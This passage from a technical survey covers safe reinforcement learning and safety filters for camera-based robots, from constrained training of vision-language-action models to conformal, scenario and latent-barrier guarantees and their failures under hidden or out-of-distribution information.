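The researchers then trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS from 64 by 64 colour images on the easiest level. One camera was on the robot and another filmed it from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy. This includes PPO, which had no cost limit, so the limit cannot be the main reason.

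In the other three tasks, a simple robot reaches goals, pushes a block or drives in a circle. Every method earned less reward using images from the robot's own camera than using numerical observations. Rewards were even lower with the outside camera, and no agent with that view learned to push the block. Images also made the cost limit harder to meet, especially with the outside camera, and the agents did not become reliably safe. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that safe learning from pixels is still an open challenge.

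None of the agents in the pixel tests had a world model. LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, which do have one, learned to steer Safety Gym's four-legged robot from images in two million steps, so a world model might help on some of the tasks where the CRAX agents failed. The older results alone aren't enough to show that it would, because the robots, tasks and cameras differ.

CRAX also gives a reason to be cautious about those older results. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval of a final score had a half-width of about 40% of the average score with three training runs and 22% with five. Hogewind and colleagues used three runs, and Huang and colleagues used five. A 94% reduction in cost is too large for such noise to explain, but small differences in reward between Safe-SLAC and LAMBDA may be due to chance.

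### Constrained training for robots that follow instructions

Since 2025, researchers have applied cost limits to vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "fetch a cup" and output robot actions. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, without an explicit measure of safety. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, SPOC, in simulated houses. Using two colour cameras, the robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both.

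They defined one cost for when the robot moves or turns objects unrelated to the task, and another for when it collides with something that could damage it. Their original objective requires every run to be free of violations. They write that reinforcement learning cannot solve this directly, so they replaced it with a limit on the average cost and trained with Lagrange multipliers.

The limits are percentages of the cost of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success alone. The table shows the object-finding task.

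| Training | Limit | Cost per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | none | 12.36 | 82.2% |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | none | 4.76 | 75.0% |
| SafeVLA, 50% | 6.18 | 5.91 | 86.8% |
| SafeVLA, 20% | 2.47 | 1.85 | 86.5% |
| SafeVLA, 10% | 1.24 | 1.16 | 82.2% |

The policy's cost settled just below each limit, as expected from the CMDP objective. Even under the strictest limit, its success rate was no lower than FLaRe's. The fixed penalty led to higher cost and lower success than either of the two stricter limits, but Zhang and colleagues tried only one penalty size. Across all tasks, they report 83.58% less cost than the best earlier method and a 3.85% improvement in success.

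When the researchers changed the colours, lighting and materials of the houses together, the cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 3.21, which is above the training limit of 2.47 but still about a quarter of FLaRe's cost. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reports tests only in simulation. In it, Zhang and colleagues write that real robots will also need external protection, such as physical barriers or filters.

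Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that the multiplier oscillates and makes the policy more cautious even in safe situations. Their method trains a reachability critic, of the kind used in latent safety filters, and uses it to divide the training data. The policy learns only from reward where the critic's value is above a threshold, and learns only to raise that value where it is below. A multiplier still sets the strength of these safety updates, but it no longer affects learning in safe situations. No shield checks the finished policy's actions, despite the method's name.

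The critic needs a margin for every image. Tayal and Nambi get it from a vision-language model that rates, for example, how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They calibrate the ratings with one yes-or-no label per episode. The label applies to every frame in the episode, so the harmless frames before a collision also count as unsafe. Across five environments, ShieldVLA averaged 57% less cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

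Fine-tuning by trial and error is a particular problem for real robots because, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, feedback from physical trials is expensive and unsafe exploration has physical consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trials into a video world model, much as SafeDreamer does for smaller agents. This model predicts future frames for each course of action. SafeDojo estimates task progress from those frames and collision risk from the latent state, then trains the policy under a cost limit.

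*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates SafeVLA policies by a stricter measure, "safe success", which requires the robot to complete the task without any violations. An average cost of 1.85 could mean that nearly every episode has a violation or two, or that most have none and a few have many. Safe success distinguishes these cases. The paper leaves the trained policies unchanged and adds a rule that chooses among candidate actions at run time, using predictions of whether each action is safe and whether the robot can still complete the task.

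## Statistical and formal guarantees for image-based safety checks

Evidence that an image-based agent is safe comes in three kinds. The simplest is a count of violations in tests, such as no spills in 60 lifts, which supports conclusions about other runs only if they resemble the tested ones. A statistical bound makes this condition explicit by specifying a distribution, as in "the filter accepts at most 2% of the dangerous actions drawn from this distribution." A proof about the physical system covers every case that meets its assumptions. For example, a car never hits the wall if it brakes as strongly as the model assumes and the measured distance is within 1 m of the true one. With a camera, the assumption about measurement error is the hardest to justify, and researchers usually have to estimate that error from data.

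### Conformal calibration

A learned filter can give every proposed action a danger score and refuse the action if its score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using held-out hazards, actions known to lead to failure. With n hazards and a chosen error level δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their scores, where

k = δ·(n + 1), rounded down.

The derivation uses only the order of the scores. The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below the threshold, which places it among the k lowest when it is ranked with the n old hazards. If the new hazard is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, the chance that the filter accepts it is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ.

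*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* applies this to a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze with a randomly placed block. The filter receives two camera images and the ball's measured position and speed. If it blocks a push, the ball brakes. With 598 hazards and an error level of 2%, δ·(n + 1) is 0.02 · 599 = 11.98, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score. A new hazard then has at most an 11/599 (1.84%) chance of getting through. Using the 12th smallest score would raise this bound to 12/599, just over 2%. Since k has to be at least 1, an error level of 0.1% would require at least 999 hazards.

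This limits the filter's mistakes, but the ball is safe only if braking works too. The paper proves that if braking always keeps a recoverable ball recoverable, a single filtered decision has a probability of at most δ of making the ball irrecoverable. In all 2,500 braking runs the researchers checked, the ball stopped and touched nothing afterwards.

### What the 2% covers

Every position is equally likely if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the old and new ones would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability holds if all the hazards come independently from one distribution and the scoring network was fixed before calibration. Hazards from the same episode tend to be alike, so the researchers used only one from each of 598 episodes. The episodes consisted of random pushes, which differ from the actions a planner proposes when heading for a goal. The paper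 leaves the extension to such planned actions for future work.

The 2% is an average over possible calibration sets. If a set contains mostly obvious hazards, the threshold is too high and the filter accepts too much. With 598 hazards, the true miss rate is between about 1.0% and 2.8% for nine sets in ten, and exceeds 2% for about one set in three.

The bound also applies only to the average across kinds of hazard. A filter that used the planner's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The walls, which never move, accounted for most of the hazards, so the filter could meet the bound while missing many collisions with the block. A filter with its own encoder, trained on safety labels, accepted 2.1% of all hazards and 2.9% of those caused by the block.

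Finally, the bound applies to a single decision, but the risk adds up over an episode. Episodes in the maze have up to 60 decisions, and about 17% of the recorded actions were hazards. At that rate, the filter would accept on average at most 60 · 0.17 · 0.02 = 0.2 hazards per episode, so at most 20% of episodes would contain an accepted hazard. Reducing this to 1% would take an error level of about 0.1%, which requires about 1,000 calibration hazards.

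### How a poor classifier keeps the bound

The derivation does not assume that the scores separate hazards from safe actions. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would still meet the bound, accepting about 2% of hazards, but it would also accept only about 2% of safe actions. A better classifier gives most safe actions lower scores than hazards, so the filter can meet the same bound while refusing fewer safe actions. The table shows the share of safe actions that filters in the maze refused at three error levels.

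| Input to the classifier | δ = 0.2% | δ = 2% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and speed only | 84.0% | 55.6% | 19.9% |
| Planner's latent state | 66.8% | 30.2% | 10.5% |
| Latent state trained on prediction and safety labels together | 64.3% | 31.8% | 10.9% |
| Latent state of a separate safety encoder | 28.0% | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Exact state, including the block | 60.0% | 25.9% | 9.2% |

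The classifier in the first row had no information about the block, so its filter refused more than half of all safe actions at the 2% level. The classifier with the exact state had all the relevant information but still refused more than the one with the safety encoder. The differences therefore reflect both what each classifier's input contained and how well the classifier was trained.

### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

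A robot's successive states depend on one another, so they are not exchangeable, and conditions can change after calibration. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore presents ACoFi, a switching filter that uses a learned safety value function and updates its threshold at every step. The critic estimates an action's safety value before the robot takes it. After the next image arrives, the filter computes a second estimate from the new latent state. If the first estimate was higher, the critic overestimated the action's safety.

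ACoFi keeps a record of these overestimates and derives a safety allowance q from them. The task policy stays in control only if the value of its action exceeds a base threshold by at least q. The allowance is set so that a share αₜ of past overestimates were larger than q, and αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than q and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ sets how fast αₜ changes. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five has an error.

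When αₜ comes close to zero, q becomes infinite. The backup policy then takes over, and no error can occur, so αₜ never falls below −λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

share of errors ≤ α + (α₁ + λ)/(λT)

For a starting value α₁ of 0.2, the limit is 25% after 100 steps and 20.5% after 1,000. These limits hold for any sequence of states, whatever their distribution.

However, an error here is a disagreement between two estimates by the same critic, not a collision. If the critic rates a hazard as safe both before and after the action, the filter records no error. The average also allows several errors in a row. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not assume that the backup policy is perfectly safe.

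They tested ACoFi on the camera version of CarGoal2, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each policy. The table shows averages per run.

| Policy | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

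ACoFi kept the learned value out of the unsafe range much more often than the fixed threshold did, while using the backup policy about as much. The paper does not report collision counts, so the size of the real safety gain is unknown. With either kind of filter, the agent reached about 80% fewer goals.

### Certificates from sampled runs

A bound on whole runs avoids adding up errors over many decisions. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) run a trained policy many times and label each run safe or unsafe. They compress the images into latent vectors and fit a barrier of the form B(z) = w·z + b. A theorem from scenario optimisation, a method for drawing conclusions from random samples, gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound depends on the number of runs, violations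 and adjustable parameters in the barrier. More parameters weaken it, because a flexible barrier can fit the sample by chance.

In the simplest case, with one parameter and no violations in N runs, the limit ε satisfies

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the violation probability is at most 0.7% with 99.9% confidence.

Prashant and Easwaran fit one cautious and one generous barrier, which give a lower and an upper estimate of the violation probability. They then continue training from starting positions that tend to lead into the region between the two barriers. They tested this with image-based policies on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on the four-legged Ant robot.

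| Task | After initial training | After further ordinary training | After training between the barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–18% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–15% |

The method narrows the estimates, but even the improved Ant policy may violate its constraint in almost one run in five. The estimates also rely on deployment runs following the same distribution as the sampled ones. They apply to one fixed policy, so they require a new sample after any further training.

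### A safety margin around a short plan

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error over several steps at once. Its planner, SLS², searches for a sequence of actions in a learned latent space and surrounds the predicted latent states with a tube, a region meant to contain the true latent state despite the world model's errors.

A one-dimensional example shows how the tube grows. Suppose each prediction can be wrong by up to 0.1. Without correction, the deviation from the plan can reach 1.0 after ten steps. If the controller halves the existing deviation at every step, the limits are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, always below 0.2. System level synthesis, a method from control theory, computes the plan and the corrections together. SLS² uses it as follows:

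1. It calibrates a region that contains the model's next one-step error with probability at least 1 − δ/T, where T is the number of steps in the plan.
2. It calibrates a failure classifier on images of violations.
3. It looks for a plan whose entire tube is on the safe side of the classifier and inside the region covered by the calibration data.
4. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new image.

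The theorem states that the latent state stays in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. At each step, the error falls outside the calibrated region with probability at most δ/T, so the probability of this happening at any of the T steps is at most δ. For δ = 10% and ten steps, the region has to cover 99% of errors.

The theorem assumes that errors during execution are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that the controller handles every error inside the calibrated region. It applies to the latent state, not the physical one, and covers only one plan of 5 to 10 steps rather than a whole task. The classifier can still misclassify a violation as safe, at its own calibrated error rate.

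The experiments do not fully satisfy these conditions. Nath and colleagues took the calibration transitions from the same expert recordings they used to train their models, and a model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data. The error level for the rope task was 0.4, so the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube, even if that level applies to a whole plan rather than to each step.

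Measured safety was much better than that. In simulation, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles (Reacher), a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. Each cell gives the share of runs that were safe, then the share that were safe and reached the goal.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |
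| Learned constraints, no tube | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| SLS² | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |

On the cube and rope tasks, the tube accounts for most of the safety gain, since the second row uses the same world model and classifier. The comparison with the reachability filter is less informative because, on the rope task, that filter was less safe than no constraint. Nath and colleagues report that its value function failed to separate safe from unsafe states. With 35 runs per task, a method with no observed violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 8%. The planner needed 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision. The researchers also moved a rope with real robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

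### Known motion and a measured vision error

Engineers who know the equations of motion can prove guarantees about the physical state. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) treats the camera as an imprecise measuring instrument. A network turns DINOv2 features into a few numbers that should be a linear function of the true state. The researchers compare these numbers with the true state in labelled images and fit an error bound that varies with position. System level synthesis then computes a tube of physical states that allows for this error, disturbances and approximations in the motion model.

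The theorem gives a deterministic guarantee that the robot satisfies every constraint over the planned period, provided that disturbances and vision errors stay within their bounds. Its weak point is the bound on the vision error, which Leeman and colleagues fit to data and which does not hold at every state. On 500 random test states, a bound fitted to 50 images covered 91.4% of the errors, and one fitted to 500 images covered 99%.

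Because the error bound depends on position, the planner can choose a route with a better view. In a simulated car park filmed from above, the car drove around a dark patch that hid the middle. It violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs. The theorem rules out violations, so in those runs either an assumption failed or the planner had not satisfied the theorem's inequalities exactly. A controller that planned as if its observations were perfect had violations in 6.5% of runs. In tests on a simulated quadrotor with an onboard camera, neither controller violated a constraint. A real wheeled robot using the method avoided the furniture in an office in all three runs. The method also kept a simulated humanoid within its limits during a backflip, but that test used joint angles and body position instead of images.

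### Proofs about a generated camera

A vision-based controller is hard to verify because nobody has an exact formula for the image a camera will take in a given state. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the camera with a generative model that produces an image from the physical state and ten other numbers, which represent variations such as lighting and road texture. The equations of motion are known.

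To check a car that starts 0.3 m from the centre of its lane, a verification program computes the range of steering commands the controller could give across all values of the ten numbers. The program uses the equations of motion to turn this into a range of next positions, and repeats the calculation for K steps. The starting state counts as verified if the whole range of positions stays in the lane at every step.

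Ma and colleagues verify 2,000 random starting states and use Hoeffding's inequality to draw a conclusion about the rest. With 95% confidence, the share of all starting states that are safe for K steps is at least

verified share − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 2,000)) = verified share − 3.0 percentage points.

If all 2,000 sampled starting states pass, at least 97% of starting states are safe. This result is probabilistic for starting states but covers the worst case for image variations, because real lighting and scenery are much harder to sample.

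The calculated range of positions can widen with each step until it crosses the edge of the lane, even if the car would stay inside. Ma and colleagues therefore train the controller to keep the range small, with extra practice on starting states that are hard to verify. They tested this method on aircraft taxiing, on lane following both in simulation and with a small physical car, and on a simulated drone. It gave higher safety bounds than three other safe-training methods. The drone had to avoid an obstacle, but the safety properties the paper lists for it are limits on height and tilt.

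Such a proof shows only that the controller is safe with the generated camera. It applies to the real camera only if every possible real image is close enough to one the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues tested this by finding the closest generated match for each image in a set of real or simulator images. The average mismatch fell as they gave the generator more numbers as input. But the theorem requires a limit on the worst mismatch, and a low average cannot rule out a rare scene, such as strong glare, that the generator never learned to produce. For the physical car, the researchers adapted the generator with only 400 labelled images.

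Image size is another limit. The lane-following and taxiing controllers used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the drone used images of 64 by 64 pixels. The drone's generated images were visibly less precise. Ma and colleagues leave high-resolution images to future research.

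## Safety information that the image encoder discards

In the example of the car and the wall, a single camera frame from 10 m away looks the same for a car at 8 m/s, which can still stop, and for one at 10 m/s, which cannot. Any filter that receives only this frame must treat the two cars alike.

At 13 m, both cars can still stop. If they coast for half a second, the slower car keeps a braking margin of 1 m, but the faster car's margin drops to −4.5 m and it will crash. Whatever its threshold, the filter must either allow coasting and let the faster car crash, or forbid it and restrict the slower car unnecessarily.

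A fiber is the set of all physical states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. If the encoder receives one frame at a time, a car 10 m away lies on the same fiber whatever its speed. More frames would separate these states, because the car's speed can be inferred from the sequence of images. In other cases, a single image shows the hazard, but the encoder discards it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats such losses and gaps in the training data as separate sources of failure.

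Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested their image-based filter on a car that always drove at 1 m/s, so the filter never had to account for a speed missing from the images. Their test with a bag of sweets involved more hidden information, because the cameras could not show where the sweets lay inside the bag.

### A margin for errors in the latent model

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, ask when a barrier on the latent state also protects the physical system. Let x be the physical state, E the encoder, z = E(x) the latent state and φ the barrier. In continuous time, the barrier condition is

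rate of change of φ ≥ −α·φ

Here α is a rate per second, and a larger α lets the barrier fall faster. (In the step-by-step inequality of earlier sections, a larger α had the opposite effect.) The policy satisfies this condition in the latent model, but the real latent state may move differently. Let γ be the largest difference between its true and predicted velocity, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The real barrier value can then fall faster than predicted by at most Lγ:

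rate of change of φ(E(x)) ≥ −α·φ(E(x)) − Lγ

Once φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, the right side is zero, so φ cannot fall any further.

Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second acts on one of them, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin Lγ/α is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, they stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

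The designers supplied the encoder in this example and made sure that it kept the distance between the vehicles. For encoders that lose safety information, a latent state counts as safe under the theorem only if no unsafe state maps to it. For single frames of the car with a top speed of 10 m/s, this rule accepts only frames in which the wall is at least 12.5 m away, and if the car has no top speed, it accepts no frames. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work.

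A learned latent model can also be too inaccurate for the theorem to help. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for a simulated drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. The largest model error they measured was 2.46, which made the margins for all three barriers negative, so the formal guarantee did not carry over to the drone. Their filter used the lowest barrier value over all states compatible with the sensor noise, rather than the value at one estimated state. With this filter, the drone still passed the gate without a collision in five of five flights, compared with one of five when the filter checked only the estimate. In 4.1% of evaluations, the single estimate passed the check but the full set did not.

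### The fiber defect

Better sensors would shrink the set of states in the drone example, but they do not shrink a fiber, which depends on the encoder. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, therefore add a second margin. Let h(x) be the true safety of a physical state, negative when the state is unsafe. On each fiber, choose a reference state x_z. The fiber defect is

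D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) among the reachable states x on the fiber

It measures how much less safe the system can be than the reference state while the latent state stays the same. If D is the largest defect on any reachable fiber, then at all times

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

The proof combines two facts. First, the barrier φ never falls below −Lγ/α, by the argument of Lutkus and colleagues. Second, the true state is at most D less safe than the reference state, and the designer must ensure that the reference state's safety is at least φ.

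Suppose one of the two vehicles may be towing a trailer that reaches up to 3 units towards the other, and the encoder discards this information. If the reference is the vehicle without a trailer, then D = 3 and the bound is −(0.5 + 3) = −3.5. A filter that enforces φ = distance − 4.5 therefore guarantees a true clearance of only 1 unit. To guarantee 4.5, it must enforce a distance of 8, and the designer must check that the vehicles can satisfy the barrier condition at that distance. The trailer does not change how the vehicles move, so its loss in the encoder cannot be detected from γ.

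### An exact model and an undetectable failure

In some systems no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues construct one with two variables:

rate of change of x₁ = u

rate of change of x₂ = x₁ − a·x₂

h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. If a is negative, x₂ grows by itself. Take a = −1, and suppose the system starts at x₁ = 0 under a policy that always chooses the action u = 0, so x₁ stays at zero. If x₂ also starts at zero, it remains there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01·eᵗ, so the system becomes unsafe after 5.3 seconds, and after 10 seconds h is about −109.

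The latent state is zero throughout both runs. The latent model predicts its motion exactly, so γ = 0, and the latent barrier 1 − x₁ stays at 1. The full history of latent states and actions is identical in the safe and unsafe runs, so a monitor that receives it cannot distinguish them. Mootz and colleagues prove that no function of the latent state can certify safety here. This is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because every fiber contains an unsafe state and their rule accepts no latent state.

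The same thing can happen with a cart that balances a pole on a track reaching 2 m to either side. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so an encoder can keep only the pole's angle and angular speed and still predict them accurately. In two simulated runs with the same initial tilt, one cart started at rest in the middle and the other 1.5 m off centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. Their latent histories were identical, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

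### When a certificate survives

The construction works only if the lost quantity never affects the latent state, the quantity grows, and safety falls without limit as it grows. If any of these conditions is not met, a certificate may still be possible.

The history contains evidence of any quantity that affects the latent state's motion. For example, the car's speed determines how the distance changes from frame to frame. If x₂ affected the motion of x₁ with strength c, an observer could recover x₂ by dividing the unexplained motion by c. This would also multiply measurement errors by 1/c, so x₂ would be hard to recover when c is small.

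A quantity that decays on its own stays bounded, which keeps the defect D finite. Mootz and colleagues tested this in the two-variable system with positive values of a, fixing x₁ at 0.5 and letting x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier is always 0.5. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so D is 0.4 and the true safety value is at least 0.1. With a = 0.25, x₂ can approach 2 and the true safety value can approach −0.5. The defect is finite in both cases, but the certificate is useful without an extra margin only when a = 0.8.

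A growing quantity is also tolerable if it can reduce safety by only a limited amount, because a fixed margin can cover the worst case. For linear systems that meet some boundedness conditions, Mootz and colleagues show that a latent barrier transfers with a finite margin if true safety does not depend on any direction that is both hidden and growing, and that no certificate exists if it does. An engineer who knows the system's equations can check for such a dependence before training a policy or a barrier.

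They also trained 60 small encoders on the cart and pole, half with an additional loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This loss lowered the median estimated fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The average model error was higher with the additional loss (1.29 against 0.96), so it did not indicate which encoders were better. The estimated bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the additional loss, and for none of the 29 encoders without it that kept the cart on the track. These are estimates from samples rather than certificates, and the encoders received the physical state instead of images.

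### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used a real robot arm to test the effect of hidden information. They distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether a failure is happening. In a prediction gap, the observations show a failure once it happens but do not allow the robot to foresee it.

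In the test of the estimation gap, the robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A colour camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature, which an infrared camera measures. The researchers trained one switching filter with both cameras and another with the colour camera alone, then ran 20 trials of each. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of its trials.

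In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot disc and overheats if it stays too long, but the colour images show the damage only after it has left the disc. The filter trained on these images learned to stop the vehicle on the disc, so the images never showed a failure even though the vehicle overheated. With infrared images added, the filter learned to accelerate off the disc.

In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. A touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication of whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. The model with touch did so once.

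Kim and colleagues also propose ways to detect the gaps before deployment. They estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes. For the wax, colour images removed 22% and infrared images 80%. Accuracy differed much less (87% with colour and 97% with infrared), because most images in the data were safe. For the rice, colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty because a spill is easy to see, so this measure cannot detect a prediction gap. They therefore also compared the outcomes the models predicted with real ones. When the two rice models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

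The remedy for the wax used the infrared camera only in training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. With only a colour camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting helps but could not measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration to set the shield's threshold, aiming to miss at most 12% of spills. The colour-only shield then blocked any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the shield with touch used a threshold of 24%. Both let the arm spill from a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only shield allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the shield with touch in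 60%. Calibration made the colour-only shield about as safe as the other, but also made it block many more harmless pours.

### A block that the planner's encoder dropped

In the wax and rice experiments, the camera could not capture the missing information. But in the maze experiment of *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the camera images show the block that the ball has to avoid.

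Mootz, Amani and Akhavian also ran the planner with each of their filters at the 2% miss level. The table shows the results alongside the refusal rates. "Jointly trained" means trained on prediction and safety labels together. The table gives goals as a share of the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and contacts as a share of all 150 episodes.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
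|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact state | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter and touched the walls far less often. It touched the walls more often than with the other two latent filters, but those filters left the ball short of its goal, without a contact, in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal. The separate encoder's 16% refusal rate and its goal rate come from different classifiers. The classifier used in the planner runs refused 19% of safe actions.

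A test of what each encoder keeps used 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball position, speed and proposed action. Only the block's position differs within a pair, which makes the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state did not judge both scenes correctly in any pair. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The two latent states in a pair were almost identical, about 80,000 times closer together than those of typical hazards from different pairs. The jointly trained version distinguished the scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the separate encoder did so in 86%.

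The paper also measures this loss from ordinary labelled data, without knowing the true state. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and calculates the percentage of safe actions that fall in the same cell as a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse these actions to avoid every recorded hazard. The percentage was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. Smaller cells give lower figures, but the separate encoder still has by far the lowest. The trained classifiers refused fewer safe actions than these percentages because they can make different decisions within a cell and are allowed to miss 2% of hazards.

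The planner's encoder lost the block even though its training method was designed to preserve information needed for control. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, for world models that predict the next latent state without reconstructing images. They prove that such a model can reach its lowest possible loss while the encoder drops every direction in which small deviations grow, such as the tilt of a balanced pole, because the remaining directions can still be predicted perfectly from their own current values. They therefore add a loss that trains the model to infer which actions led from one latent state to a later one. On a balancing task, this raised a linear controller's success rate from 0% to 100% in ten trials, although planners that search through action sequences had succeeded in at least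 90% without it. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction of the actions forces the encoder to keep every direction that actions can influence. The ball's pushes cannot move the block, so this result does not guarantee that the encoder keeps it.

The maze results come from one environment and one world model, and Mootz, Amani and Akhavian trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each. The comparison might differ for a world model that reconstructs images, because such a model is trained to reproduce the whole image, including the block when it is visible.

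### What this means for shields

The limit applies beyond the maze. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that if two states share a latent state, any filter that uses only the latent state and the action makes the same decision in both. This covers safety value functions, barriers, monitors of model error, and shields that simulate futures in the world model. If the latent state contains no information about the block, the simulated futures have the same distribution wherever the block is, so running more of them does not help. A policy trained under a cost limit also cannot tell the two states apart if it acts on that latent state.

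A shield that processes the image separately can keep safety information that the planner's encoder discards. The object detector of Hunt and colleagues does this for the obstacles it was trained to find, and the safety encoder in the maze does it with a latent state of only 20 numbers. Neither can recover information that is missing from the observation, so a second encoder for colour images would not have measured the temperature of the wax.

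## Wrong predictions outside the training data

A safety filter can fail even when the encoder keeps everything that matters, unlike the maze planner's encoder, which dropped the block that the ball had to avoid. The filter relies on a world model to predict where an action leads, and those predictions can be wrong if the recordings used to train the model don't contain the hazard.

### An imagined car that jumps out of danger

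*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training recordings never show the car inside the rectangle. The world model predicts that a car driving into the rectangle will jump out to a safe position.

The safety value function learns from such predictions. Suppose the car is one step from the rectangle, its current margin is 4, and every action takes it inside, where the margin is −1. The safety Bellman equation should give min{4, −1} = −1. If the world model instead predicts a familiar, safe position with a value of 3, the equation gives min{4, 3} = 3. The filter then lets the car drive on, and states that lead to this one also get values that are too high. The backup policy learns from the same predictions, so it may steer into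 the rectangle to escape another hazard.

The error is in the transition, so checking whether the predicted scene looks familiar does not reveal it, because the car's new position is an ordinary one. Seo and colleagues trained one detector to judge how common a latent state is in the recordings, and another to judge how common the latent state and action are together. The filter built on the first detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states) of 0.77, and the filter built on the second had 0.92.

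### Gaps in the data
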